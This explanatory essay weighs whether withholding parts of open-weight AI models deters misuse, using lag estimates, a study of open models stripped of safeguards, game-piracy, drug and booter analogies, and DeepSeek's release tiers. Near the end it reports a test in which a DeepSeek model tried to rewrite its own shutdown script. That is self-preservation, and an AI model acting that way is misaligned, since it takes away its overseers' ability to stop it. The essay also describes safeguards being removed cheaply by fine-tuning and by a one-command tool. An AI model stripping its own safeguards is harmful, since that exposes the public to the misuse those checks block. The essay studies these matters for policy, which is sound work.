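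An incomplete substitute for Mythos Preview arrived sooner than past trends suggested. Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber abilities. If progress had then continued at its usual pace and open models had stayed at least four months behind, an open equivalent would have taken at least 11 months to arrive.

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software during the delay. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users.

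### The general lag between open and closed models

For abilities without such a direct comparison, researchers usually estimate the delay from the lag between open and closed models. They take the best open model, find the earliest closed model that did as well, and count the months between the two releases.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this lag as preparation time for defenders. The institute tested models on 70 separate tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on simulated company networks. One of these networks requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI tested the same open model, GLM-5.2, in July.

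Epoch measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results on nine public tests with results on eight whose data is private.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
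| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Most of the recent estimates fall between four and seven months. The higher figure for private tests suggests that public tests overstate what open models can do, perhaps because developers tune the models for those tests or because the questions end up in the training data. If so, the delay from withholding an ability may last longer than the public scores imply.

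The trend is unclear. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from between six and ten months through most of 2025. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four over roughly the same period, but the gap in index points hardly changed, rising from about seven to eight. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

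The average lag in months can differ from the wait for a particular capability. Open developers can take longer than average to match a jump like Mythos Preview, while one that concentrates on a single skill can match that skill early. The figures also depend on a few companies continuing to publish their best weights. They are little help in estimating the delay for narrow parts such as voice encoders, where an open substitute may exist before the developer withholds anything.

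The lag best estimates the delay for people who rely on public downloads. A state agency that steals weights or trains its own models may wait less. Someone who wants to run a model privately at home may wait longer, because the strongest open models need expensive hardware. Commey cites Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer recommends at least 64 specialised chips. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

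Paying a company to run the model removes most of that extra delay. In one of Anthropic's sessions, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. Vonk reports that this would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. But a misuser who pays Z.ai to run the model has to send every request to Z.ai, and so loses the privacy that makes open weights attractive.

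## Whether friction deters misuse: the evidence

A six-month delay reduces harm only if some people would have misused the model during those months and didn't do the same damage with something else. Evidence that withholding part of a model works can therefore mean three different things, shown here for a missing voice encoder.

| Claim | Example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The part was unavailable | MegaTTS 3 had no public encoder for about four months | The dates when the model and the replacement came out |
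| Some people didn't misuse the model as a result | A would-be impersonator found the encoder missing and gave up on MegaTTS 3 | The amount of misuse, and an estimate of what it would have been after a complete release |
| Total harm fell | Fewer people lost money to callers using cloned voices | The harm from all models and tools, and an estimate of what it would have been |

Deterrence and total harm are hard to measure because both require a comparison with a complete release that never happened. They also require counts of misuse, which the developer of an open-weight model can't collect. Victims' reports seldom help, because someone tricked into sending money by a cloned voice may not know that it was cloned, let alone which model produced it. Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice's code because of misuse but gave no figures.

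Withholding part of a model can also deter misuse of that model without reducing harm. After Mistral withheld Voxtral's encoder, an impersonator could use Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS instead. Mistral might reasonably prefer that its own model wasn't involved, but the victim would be no better off.

### OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2

When OpenAI finished its staged release of GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had looked for actual misuse and for plans, code and documentation on public forums, because they considered discussion there an early sign of private development.

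Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, including a few who announced explicit plans. But the researchers write that these people showed little understanding of machine learning, and that the discussions had declined by mid-May. They attributed the interest to media attention. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and forum monitoring was unlikely to reveal those experiments.

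The forums may have been quiet because withholding the larger models led unskilled people to lose interest, or because GPT-2 wasn't much use to spammers. Solaiman and colleagues note that it was still hard to make a language model produce convincing template messages consistently without a lot of human oversight.

The months after the full release help to separate these explanations. If withholding the model had been limiting misuse, misuse should have risen once anyone could download it. OpenAI continued to monitor misuse, and its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports fewer experiments with misuse after the initial burst of discussion in spring 2019, and no successful deployments. Discussion of misuse tracked media coverage. Professional threat analysts saw no discernible change in the operations of state-backed groups, and judged that language models might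 not be worth much investment because nobody had convincingly shown that they were better than existing ways of generating text.

Low demand therefore looks like the better explanation for GPT-2, but the evidence covers only about six months after the full release, and people who lost interest in early 2019 might not have checked back.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) reported similar findings in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drawing on a much larger collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground. They found that low-skilled offenders had gained little from AI coding tools because they could already get ready-made scripts. AI had made more difference in trades that were already highly automated, such as social media bots and search-engine fraud. But they also found encouraging signs that guardrails were limiting new kinds of harm, so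 low demand isn't the only thing limiting misuse.

Most of the offenders who adopted AI used mainstream products, so the result is probably better evidence about refusals and account bans than about incomplete releases. It also predates GLM-5.3. Offenders who saw little use for 2025 models may see more use for one that can build working attacks.

### How a few people remove friction for many

There is some demand for models that don't refuse requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) surveys the supply of open-weight models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for telltale keywords and went through everything 15 prolific producers had published. It found 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages that hold a model's files, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them into categories.

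Between January 2024 and early March 2026, at least 1,055 producers published 3,471 original models without safeguards. Other accounts repackaged each of these 2.4 times on average, mostly by compressing it to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies, and one of them made 36%. Only 24% of the producers also redistributed models, so the people who remove safeguards are mostly not the ones who spread the results.

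Removing safeguards also became easier in late 2025, when somebody released a tool that removes them with one command. Before then, it took a working knowledge of a model's internals. Production rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend these models. GPT-5 classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, a category that covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

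The timing of these applications is some of the best evidence that small obstacles matter. Developers were publishing about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the new tool, around the time it became easy to install these models from a popular registry. More people seem to have built applications when installation got easier, even though the supply of models hadn't yet jumped. But AI applications of every kind were multiplying in 2025, and 10a Labs has no comparison group of ordinary applications.

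The base models changed too. Models from Chinese developers accounted for 1% of the new repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the shift mainly to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models, which suggests that people modify whatever good open-weight model is available.

A skill barrier lasts only until a skilled person shares their work. In the 10a Labs study, about a thousand producers supplied modified models to everyone else, and it would take only one person to rebuild a missing encoder and share it. The comparison is imperfect because rebuilding a part can take many more resources than removing refusals. 10a Labs also studied only models that somebody had already modified. The barrier remains if nobody capable wants a missing part enough to rebuild and share it.

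Although redistribution is concentrated in three accounts, others could probably take it over, because much of the work is semi-automated conversion. One of the three had made 936 of the copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts its models, but 10a Labs says they persist downstream.

No person checked GPT-5's classifications, and 10a Labs didn't measure how many were wrong or how many relevant repositories the search missed. The study counts repositories rather than users or victims, so a hacking tool that nobody ever ran counts as much as a popular one. A model in the dataset may also still refuse some requests. In work by Sokhansanj (2025) that 10a Labs cites, such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests. The study is good evidence that safeguards get removed, but it can't show how much harm followed.

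### Which users friction could stop

"Opportunistic" and "determined" are rough labels. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes potential misusers more exactly by six attributes, each with four or five tiers: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Three of these directly affect whether someone can get past a missing part.

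| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | What past cases required |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Uses existing interfaces; runs own models; builds systems around models; changes the weights; extends what is possible | Restoring Chameleon's image output meant changing the weights |
| Money | Under $1,000; to $50,000; to $1 million; to $10 million; more | Under $20 of computing for Chameleon; about $50,000 for GPT-2 |
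| Time | Under a day; to a week; to a month; to six months; more | A week's wait for LLaMA; about six months for GPT-2 |

Money is rarely the main obstacle. Zhang cites an analysis of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. Most of those plotters could have paid for the Chameleon repair, but probably few could have carried it out. Friction is therefore most likely to stop someone who can only use existing interfaces, works alone and wants a quick result. But redistribution can lower the required skill to the lowest tier, as the voice-cloning web page for MegaTTS 3 did.

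Delay is a weaker obstacle than the table might suggest. In data Zhang cites on American terrorism cases, the middle half of plots took about 20 to 95 days to plan. A four-month delay would outlast most of these plots, but only if planning starts soon after the model's release. Anyone who starts in the fifth month can use the replacement immediately.

The first of Zhang's two worked profiles is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone for one to six months with less than $1,000. Zhang codes this person as able to run their own models but describes them as having little experience beyond consumer interfaces. The discrepancy matters a lot for friction, because someone used only to chatbots might never get an incomplete model working, whereas someone who runs models at home needs only to wait for a replacement for the missing part and download it.

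The other profile is a five-person criminal group with at least $50,000, good technical skills and a time horizon of a week or less. It could afford many repairs but wouldn't want to wait for them. If a model were missing a part, the group would probably switch to another tool, which would protect nobody if that tool worked equally well.

Zhang covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many of the people who might misuse a speech model are probably less committed than people who would attempt such attacks. Friction is more likely to stop a pupil who wants to embarrass a teacher with a fake recording, for example. But no one knows what share of any model's misusers belongs to each type in the taxonomy, so it can help identify who might give up but not estimate how much misuse that would prevent.

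### Better-measured cases from other fields

Researchers have measured deterrence more convincingly where sales, prices or hospital records show what people did.

#### Copy protection in games

Denuvo is software that stops people from running unauthorised copies of PC games until someone cracks it. The economist William Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week reduced a game's revenue by 20%, and one after six weeks reduced it by 5%. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that a crack after 12 weeks caused almost no loss.

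Volckmann found no characteristics, such as price or user ratings, that predicted how soon a game was cracked, so games cracked early are a reasonable comparison for games cracked late. Some people evidently bought a game because they couldn't yet get it free, so temporary friction changed their behaviour. The amounts are approximate because Volckmann estimated sales from user reviews and player counts.

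Games earn most of their money soon after release, which makes a 12-week delay unusually valuable. A voice encoder is about as useful to a fraudster in the fourth month as in the first, so the same delay would prevent at most 12 weeks of misuse.

Game cracking also depends on a small number of skilled suppliers. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that Denuvo went to court in September against an anonymous cracker called voices38. A more general bypass had appeared at the end of 2025, but some players avoided it because it gives a hacker's software deep access to their computers. Similar distrust probably deters some people from using unofficial encoders.

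The lawsuit seems to have had a wider effect. *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that a second group announced it was stopping after Denuvo's owner asked the court for help in identifying voices38. voices38, however, wrote that everything would continue as normal. An AI developer might also deter a few key suppliers by suing, but not over copying that its own licence permits.

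#### Controls on methamphetamine ingredients

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of precursors, the chemicals that people use to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what followed:

- **Availability:** the price tripled, and purity fell from 90% to 20%.
- **Use:** methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%.
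- **Wider harm:** there was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The price returned to normal within four months, but purity and hospital admissions took up to 18 months to rise back to near their old levels. Withholding part of an AI model might similarly keep reducing misuse after a replacement appears, if some of the people who gave up never try again.

Later, milder controls on methamphetamine precursors had much less effect. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain them. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that these laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. It found no change in consumption, apparently because users switched to other supplies, including from Mexico. People with colds still had to show identification and accept limits on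 what they could buy. We would expect a similar result from withholding a voice model's encoder when another open model already clones voices, because misusers could switch to that model while legitimate users would still be inconvenienced.

Drug makers also need new precursors for every batch, so a shortage continues to affect them. A replacement encoder can be reused indefinitely and copied almost for free. Even the large disruption of 1995 may therefore overstate how much withholding an encoder would deter misuse.

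#### Attacks for hire

Takedowns of "booter" websites are a closer digital parallel. For a few dollars a month, these sites let unskilled customers knock other people offline by flooding their connections with traffic. In December 2022 police seized 49 of the sites' domains, taking about half of the working services offline. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but for at most about six weeks. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had little effect.

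More than half of the services from the first wave returned, typically within a day, but under new addresses that attracted 80–90% less traffic. Evidently many customers didn't follow a service even when it was easy to reach. Something similar could happen with an incomplete model if a replacement for the missing part is public but hard to find. Unlike a booter's customers, though, a user who has downloaded the part no longer depends on a website.

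Warnings worked for longer than the seizures. In 2017 and 2018 British police bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booter services that the attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stayed level for six months while attacks on other countries rose, and that the effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended. Many customers wrongly believe using a booter is legal, which may be why a warning helped. Kyutai's list of prohibited uses for Pocket TTS may help in the same way.

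### A study that could settle the question

A laboratory experiment could measure part of the effect cheaply. Zhang describes trials that compare the work of participants given an AI model with that of participants without it. Researchers could instead give some unskilled volunteers a complete speech model and others the same model without its encoder, then ask everyone to clone a consenting actor's voice. They could repeat the test once a replacement encoder is public.

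The difference in success rates would show how many people the omission stops. Commey's baseline assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, and the experiment would replace that assumption with a measurement for at least one kind of omission. But volunteers follow instructions, so the experiment couldn't show how many people want to misuse the model or what those people do when they fail.

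For that, researchers would need abuse reports about similar models released with and without the part. Comparing the totals alone would be misleading, because one model might be better or more popular. Dobkin and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by using difference-in-differences, comparing changes over time in states that passed their laws at different dates.

Suppose investigators trace 100 fraudulent recordings a month to a complete model and 20 to one released without its encoder. After someone publishes a replacement encoder, the numbers become 120 and 60. Recordings traced to the complete model rose by 20%, so without the replacement, those traced to the incomplete model would probably have risen from 20 to 24. The other 36 recordings a month are an estimate of the misuse that the missing encoder had been preventing.

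Researchers would also need the total number of fraudulent recordings from all models. If that total rises by 36 a month more than expected, the omission had been reducing harm. If it follows its earlier trend, the fraudsters had already been using other models.

There are several practical difficulties:

- **Tracing:** investigators would have to identify which model made a recording, often after a phone line had degraded the sound.
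- **Small numbers:** a count of 25 a month commonly varies by about five through chance alone, which could hide a 20% effect. At 400 a month, chance variation is only about 5%.
- **Timing:** people may rebuild a part soonest when demand for it is rising, and the rising demand would increase misuse as well. Volckmann could look for such patterns in 86 games, but there are far fewer incomplete speech models.

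A developer that plans to publish everything eventually could avoid the timing problem by randomising the order of release. For example, it could prepare versions of a speech model for different languages and add voice cloning to them in random order, a few months apart. Fraudsters usually need to speak their victims' language, so countries whose version still lacked voice cloning would serve as a comparison. Some people would use one version for another language, much as methamphetamine crossed state lines, so the measured effect would be smaller than the real one. Before the first release, the developer would also have to agree with police and banks in each country on a common way of recording voice fraud.

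## Whether risk moves to less careful actors

Withholding Voxtral's encoder is useless against an impersonator who switches to Qwen3-TTS. Some critics argue that restriction can be worse than useless, because it pushes people from developers who take precautions to those who don't, so misuse continues where fewer people can see or limit it.

### The displacement argument

The argument has four steps, and each depends on something that may not be true:

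1. A careful developer withholds a model or part of one. This matters only if people would have used that part to do harm.
2. Demand remains. Enough of the people who wanted the part must keep looking for it, although many customers of seized booter sites evidently didn't follow them to new addresses.
3. Users move to a rival with fewer safeguards. The rival's model must be available and good enough. It must also be more dangerous than the careful developer's complete model would have been.
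4. The careful developer loses its influence over users and can no longer see the misuse. It must have had some influence and some view of misuse in the first place.

The third condition is hard to meet when both models are open-weight. If Mistral had published the encoder, people would have run the complete Voxtral on their own machines, and nothing would have stopped them from copying a stranger's voice. People can also run Qwen3-TTS on their own machines with nothing to stop them from doing this, so an impersonator who switches to it is no freer than one with the complete Voxtral would have been.

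The fourth condition often fails too. Developers can't watch what people do with published weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out, however, that model-hosting companies know which models their customers use, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. But if Mistral had released the encoder, it generally couldn't have seen who was cloning whose voice. Withholding the encoder probably lets Mistral see more of this activity, because some people who want a custom voice now send their recordings to Mistral's service.

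When a company turns people away from a hosted service, it can no longer see what they do, so the argument that risk moves to less careful actors is stronger against the identity checks for Claude Mythos than against a missing encoder.

### Displacement or substitution

Displacement covers only the people who would have used the careful developer's model if it had not been restricted. If people would have chosen a less careful developer's model anyway, perhaps because it is cheaper, better or easier to install, their choice is ordinary substitution.

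Suppose 100 fraudsters a month want to clone a voice. If Mistral publishes Voxtral's encoder, 30 use Voxtral and 70 use Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS. If Mistral withholds it, 26 of the 30 switch to Qwen3-TTS and four give up. An investigator would then find 96 fraudsters using Qwen3-TTS and might blame the restriction for all of them, though it displaced only 26.

In this invented case, withholding the encoder reduces fraud by 4% if those who switch do as much harm as they would have with Voxtral. The restriction backfires only if switching makes each of the 26 who switch at least 15% more harmful (4 ÷ 26). That seems unlikely when both models run unsupervised on a laptop, but it is more plausible when an attacker leaves a hosted service that might have closed their account.

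### Voice cloning

The dates suggest that Voxtral's incomplete release mostly led people to substitute other models. Qwen3-TTS had already been out for two months, so anyone who wanted to clone voices locally did not need to wait for Mistral's decision. ZONOS2, another fully open model with voice cloning, followed in June.

Displacement is more plausible for the 2025 releases. Kyutai published its restricted model in July 2025, and Microsoft published VibeVoice, which could imitate any voice from a recording, in August. Someone who gave up on Kyutai's model could have switched to VibeVoice a few weeks later. But Microsoft wasn't obviously less careful, since it withdrew the code after 11 days and restricted new voices in its next speech model. Kyutai itself released Pocket TTS, which clones voices, in January 2026.

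The argument divides developers into careful and careless ones, which doesn't fit speech models well because the same company can be strict about one release and relaxed about another. Mistral withheld an encoder in 2026, but in July 2025 Özcan and colleagues cited Mistral as an example of a company without an extensive safety framework, because it had published only an approach to moderating inputs and nothing on testing for dangerous abilities.

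There appear to be no published figures on how many users move from a restricted speech model to an open one. Download counts can't show this because they don't identify people or their purposes.

Displacement would be hard to detect even with better data. When a developer withholds a part from the start, people stay with the models they were already using, so use of rival models may not jump. A withdrawal gives researchers a clearer test. If downloads of rival models rose much more than downloads of speech models that can't clone voices after Microsoft removed VibeVoice's code on 5 September 2025, some users probably switched. The test would still be imperfect, because many people could keep using their copies of VibeVoice.

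Lawful users may be more likely than fraudsters to switch to another model. A game studio that needs custom voices and wants to run the model itself has little use for Voxtral's presets. But Voxtral's licence forbids commercial use, so the studio would have needed another model or a separate agreement even if Mistral had included the encoder.

### The marginal risk of one encoder

Kapoor and colleagues designed a framework for assessing marginal risk, which here means the harm that publishing Voxtral's encoder would have added. The analyst identifies the threat, establishes the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the uncertainties. The table applies these six steps to a fraudster who clones a private person's voice to trick a relative into sending money.

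| Step | Question | Answer for Voxtral's encoder in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and to whom? | A fraudster with modest technical skill imitates someone in a phone call to their family |
| Existing risk | Could this happen without the encoder? | Yes, with Qwen3-TTS, copies of VibeVoice or the unofficial MegaTTS 3 encoder |
| Existing defences | What already limits the damage? | Relatives can ring back on a known number, and banks can question unusual payments |
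| Marginal risk | What would the encoder add? | Perhaps more convincing voices in some languages |
| New defences | Could people defend against the added risk? | Ringing back works equally well against any model |
| Uncertainty | What is the answer based on? | Public release dates, with no count of frauds by model |

The fourth step would be the easiest to improve. Mistral compared Voxtral's cloned voices with those of ElevenLabs, but the more relevant comparison is with the best model that people could already download. Researchers could have native speakers listen to clones from both models over a phone line and say which sound like the real person. If Voxtral did much better in a language that Qwen3-TTS handles badly, publishing the encoder might add a real risk for speakers of that language, even if it added almost none for others.

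On present evidence, the marginal risk from publishing the encoder looks small. This weakens the case for withholding it, because withholding can't prevent more harm than publication would have added. It also weakens the displacement argument, because if the two models are close to interchangeable for a fraudster, it makes little difference which one they use.

The answer also depends on the date. ByteDance withheld its encoder in March 2025, before Qwen3-TTS or VibeVoice was available, so an analyst at the time would have had to compare MegaTTS 3 with older tools.

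Kapoor and colleagues examined past research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams and cyberattacks, and found that in most cases it didn't clearly assess marginal risk. They think this partly explains why the debate about open models has been so contentious. The studies covered different steps of the framework and started from different assumptions.

### Attackers' choice of models

The evidence is better for cyberattacks than for speech, because a government agency has described what attackers use. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that attackers were using automated hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These frameworks were originally designed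 for testing an organisation's own defences.

Resold access is the clearer sign of displacement. An attacker who buys it still uses a hosted model, but through a middleman, perhaps because the developer has banned them or would ask who they are. Some buyers may only want a lower price. The requests still reach the developer's servers, so the developer has some chance of spotting the attack, though under somebody else's account.

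The use of open models is harder to interpret because it fits the displacement argument, but cost could also explain it. A criminal who runs thousands of automated attempts has good reason to choose a cheap model whatever Anthropic or OpenAI permits, and the NCSC stresses lower costs in its account. To tell the two explanations apart, investigators would need to know what these attackers used before and whether a hosted service had turned them away.

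The timing doesn't settle the question either. The rise began shortly after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building attacks in Anthropic's tests. Some attackers may have been waiting for a model like that. If so, Anthropic's restriction delayed them from April until the end of August and then stopped working. That would mean restriction helps only for a limited time, not that it caused harm.

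The attacks may not have needed a frontier model. The NCSC said that none of the exploited weaknesses were "new or novel", and that the tools gave attackers no new capability. It was concerned that AI made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An attacker doing routine work has little use for Mythos's strongest abilities, so withholding them wouldn't have changed which model the attacker picked.

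The evidence from speech and cyberattacks mostly suggests that misusers would have switched to alternatives even without restrictions. Restrictions probably displace some misuse, and resold accounts are the best example, but nobody has shown that this displacement outweighs the misuse that restrictions prevent.

### The Open-Weight Paradox

The strongest case against restriction is about legitimate users, especially those in countries that can't build their own models. Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative may move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it.

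Computing power is concentrated in a few countries. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI models run on. China and the United States together had nearly as many regions with these chips as the rest of the world combined. The United States also had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance. A government elsewhere can download an open-weight model and adapt it on hardware it already owns. Without that option, it has to use a weaker model or send its citizens' data to a foreign company.

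Gomes expects three consequences if the downloads disappear. People will use AI through unofficial channels, countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to providers outside Western regulation. The paper compares three policies:

| Policy | Where Gomes expects the activity to go |
|---|---|
| Restriction with no supervised alternative | Unofficial tools, offshore providers and illegal suppliers |
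| Restriction plus monitored, subsidised cloud access | Mostly the monitored services, except for people trying to avoid oversight |
| Open weights plus controls built into the chips | Many kinds of hardware, with the chips checking compliance |

The evidence for these movements is indirect. For example, by December 2025 US authorities had dismantled a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past export controls. The case shows that demand can survive a restriction when the goods are valuable and hard to replace. But the smugglers were still buying the restricted product, so the case is weak evidence of whether people switch to a less careful supplier.

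A Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders found that 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using public AI tools their employer had banned. This is good evidence that people ignore bans at work, but weak evidence that they move to less careful developers, because the staff could have been using ChatGPT or another mainstream product. The 10a Labs figures on modified models are also inconclusive, since 10a Labs attributes the growing share of Chinese models mainly to the wide availability of Alibaba's models.

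Gomes also argues that the real weakness is fine-tuning, which restricting downloads doesn't address. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. So keeping the weights private doesn't protect a model if customers can retrain it. A developer that hosts its model can still inspect the training examples, close the account and stop offering fine-tuning, none of which is possible with open weights.

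This objection only partly applies to an incomplete release. A health service in Brazil could run the public version of Voxtral on its own computers to read out appointment reminders in a preset voice, if Mistral licensed that use. The objection still applies when the service needs the missing part, for example to recreate a patient's voice. Mistral's hosted cloning is a supervised alternative in Gomes's sense, but Mistral is a foreign provider and charges for access.

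Gomes prefers to keep weights open and put the controls in the hardware. Chips would record or prove what kind of work they were doing, and would limit work that lacked such proof. An international body similar to the one for nuclear energy would oversee the system. This might help with models that need racks of specialised chips, but it would do little about Pocket TTS, which runs on an ordinary laptop. Gomes acknowledges that any such scheme has to deal with existing hardware, among other practical problems.

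### The cost to people building defences

Cohen, of the Brown University team, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed countermeasures more than it slowed replication. If that is right, restricting a model can hurt defenders even when it pushes no one to another model.

Withholding GPT-2's full weights hindered detection research, but only to a limited extent. OpenAI published samples of the full model's text in May 2019, so outsiders could train detectors on them six months before they could download the weights. During that time they couldn't choose the prompts or the settings, or test their detectors on text from fine-tuned versions of the model. OpenAI's partners could study some of this.

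Mistral's hosted service gives detector researchers more than OpenAI's samples did, because they can choose the text and the voice. At the launch price, 10,000 cloned clips of 150 characters each would cost $24. Hosted models change and disappear, though, which is a more serious problem than the price. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when companies regularly retire closed models, other researchers can't reproduce earlier results, and Mistral has already marked Voxtral TTS as deprecated. Safety filters can also block the work, as when Hugging Face's security team couldn't get hosted models to analyse attack code.

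A developer could reduce this drawback by giving the encoder privately to a few detection laboratories. If there were ten, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 1%. That risk seems acceptable in exchange for better detectors, at least until a good replacement is public.

Voxtral's missing encoder also holds back detection less as more misusers switch to other models. If most voice fraudsters already use Qwen3-TTS, detector researchers need samples from that model, and they can generate as many as they like. Cohen's objection is strongest when misusers have a private copy of a model and researchers have none. That could have happened with GPT-2, since several groups had replicated it privately before the Brown team published.

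### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Even when the marginal risk of a release is small, defenders of withholding can argue that small risks add up, as Tse and colleagues warned about successive releases. If ten speech models each raise the total harm from voice fraud by 3%, together they raise it by 34%.

The tenth voice-cloning model may add no harm if the first nine already do everything a fraudster needs. Harm accumulates when each model offers something new, for instance by covering more languages, running on cheaper computers or being easier to install.

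Marginal risk is a poor measure of responsibility when several developers release at once. Suppose four companies publish equally good encoders in the same week. Each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference, because the other three would have been enough, yet together the four releases made voice cloning available to everyone. One company's refusal to release wouldn't have protected anybody by itself, but the encoder could have stayed unavailable only if all four had refused.

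The claim that a rival will publish is also sometimes only a forecast. Mistral could point to a model that people were already downloading, but in April 2026 Anthropic had no open equivalent of Mythos Preview. Publishing the weights then would have given attackers the model months before GLM-5.3 arrived.

Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous. They see this as a reason for common standards, which would leave people fewer companies to switch to, whereas proponents of the displacement argument see it as a reason for careful companies to give up. Common standards would only work if developers in other countries adopted similar limits, including the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

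### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on serious risks, which for the first time set out when it would keep a model's weights private. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) explains that hosting a model and releasing its weights now need separate approvals, so DeepSeek may offer a model on its own servers without releasing the weights.

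In a recent test, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those guardrails.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns a model to a separate tier for each area. A model with an ordinary overall score can therefore still face restrictions because it is unusually good at hacking. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, gives the fullest account of the tiers.

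| Tier | Model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against fixed red lines, tests without guardrails, and approval by the company's ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
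| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

At L2, DeepSeek says it will prefer safeguards that still work after release. Filtering the training data is one such safeguard, but leaving out a component works only until someone supplies a replacement.

The tiers take marginal risk into account, so they partly reflect the logic of displacement. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 40 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 60. A new DeepSeek model that scores 45 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes an open-weight model that scores 50, the DeepSeek model drops into L1 without having changed. One careless company can therefore loosen the rule for a more careful one, and the limit can keep rising as long as some company is willing to release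 a stronger model first.

DeepSeek has a partial safeguard against this. According to 程, its assessments must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal contribution. The cumulative contribution is the right quantity to track if small risks add up, but recording it doesn't stop a release, and the L1 conditions don't appear to limit it.

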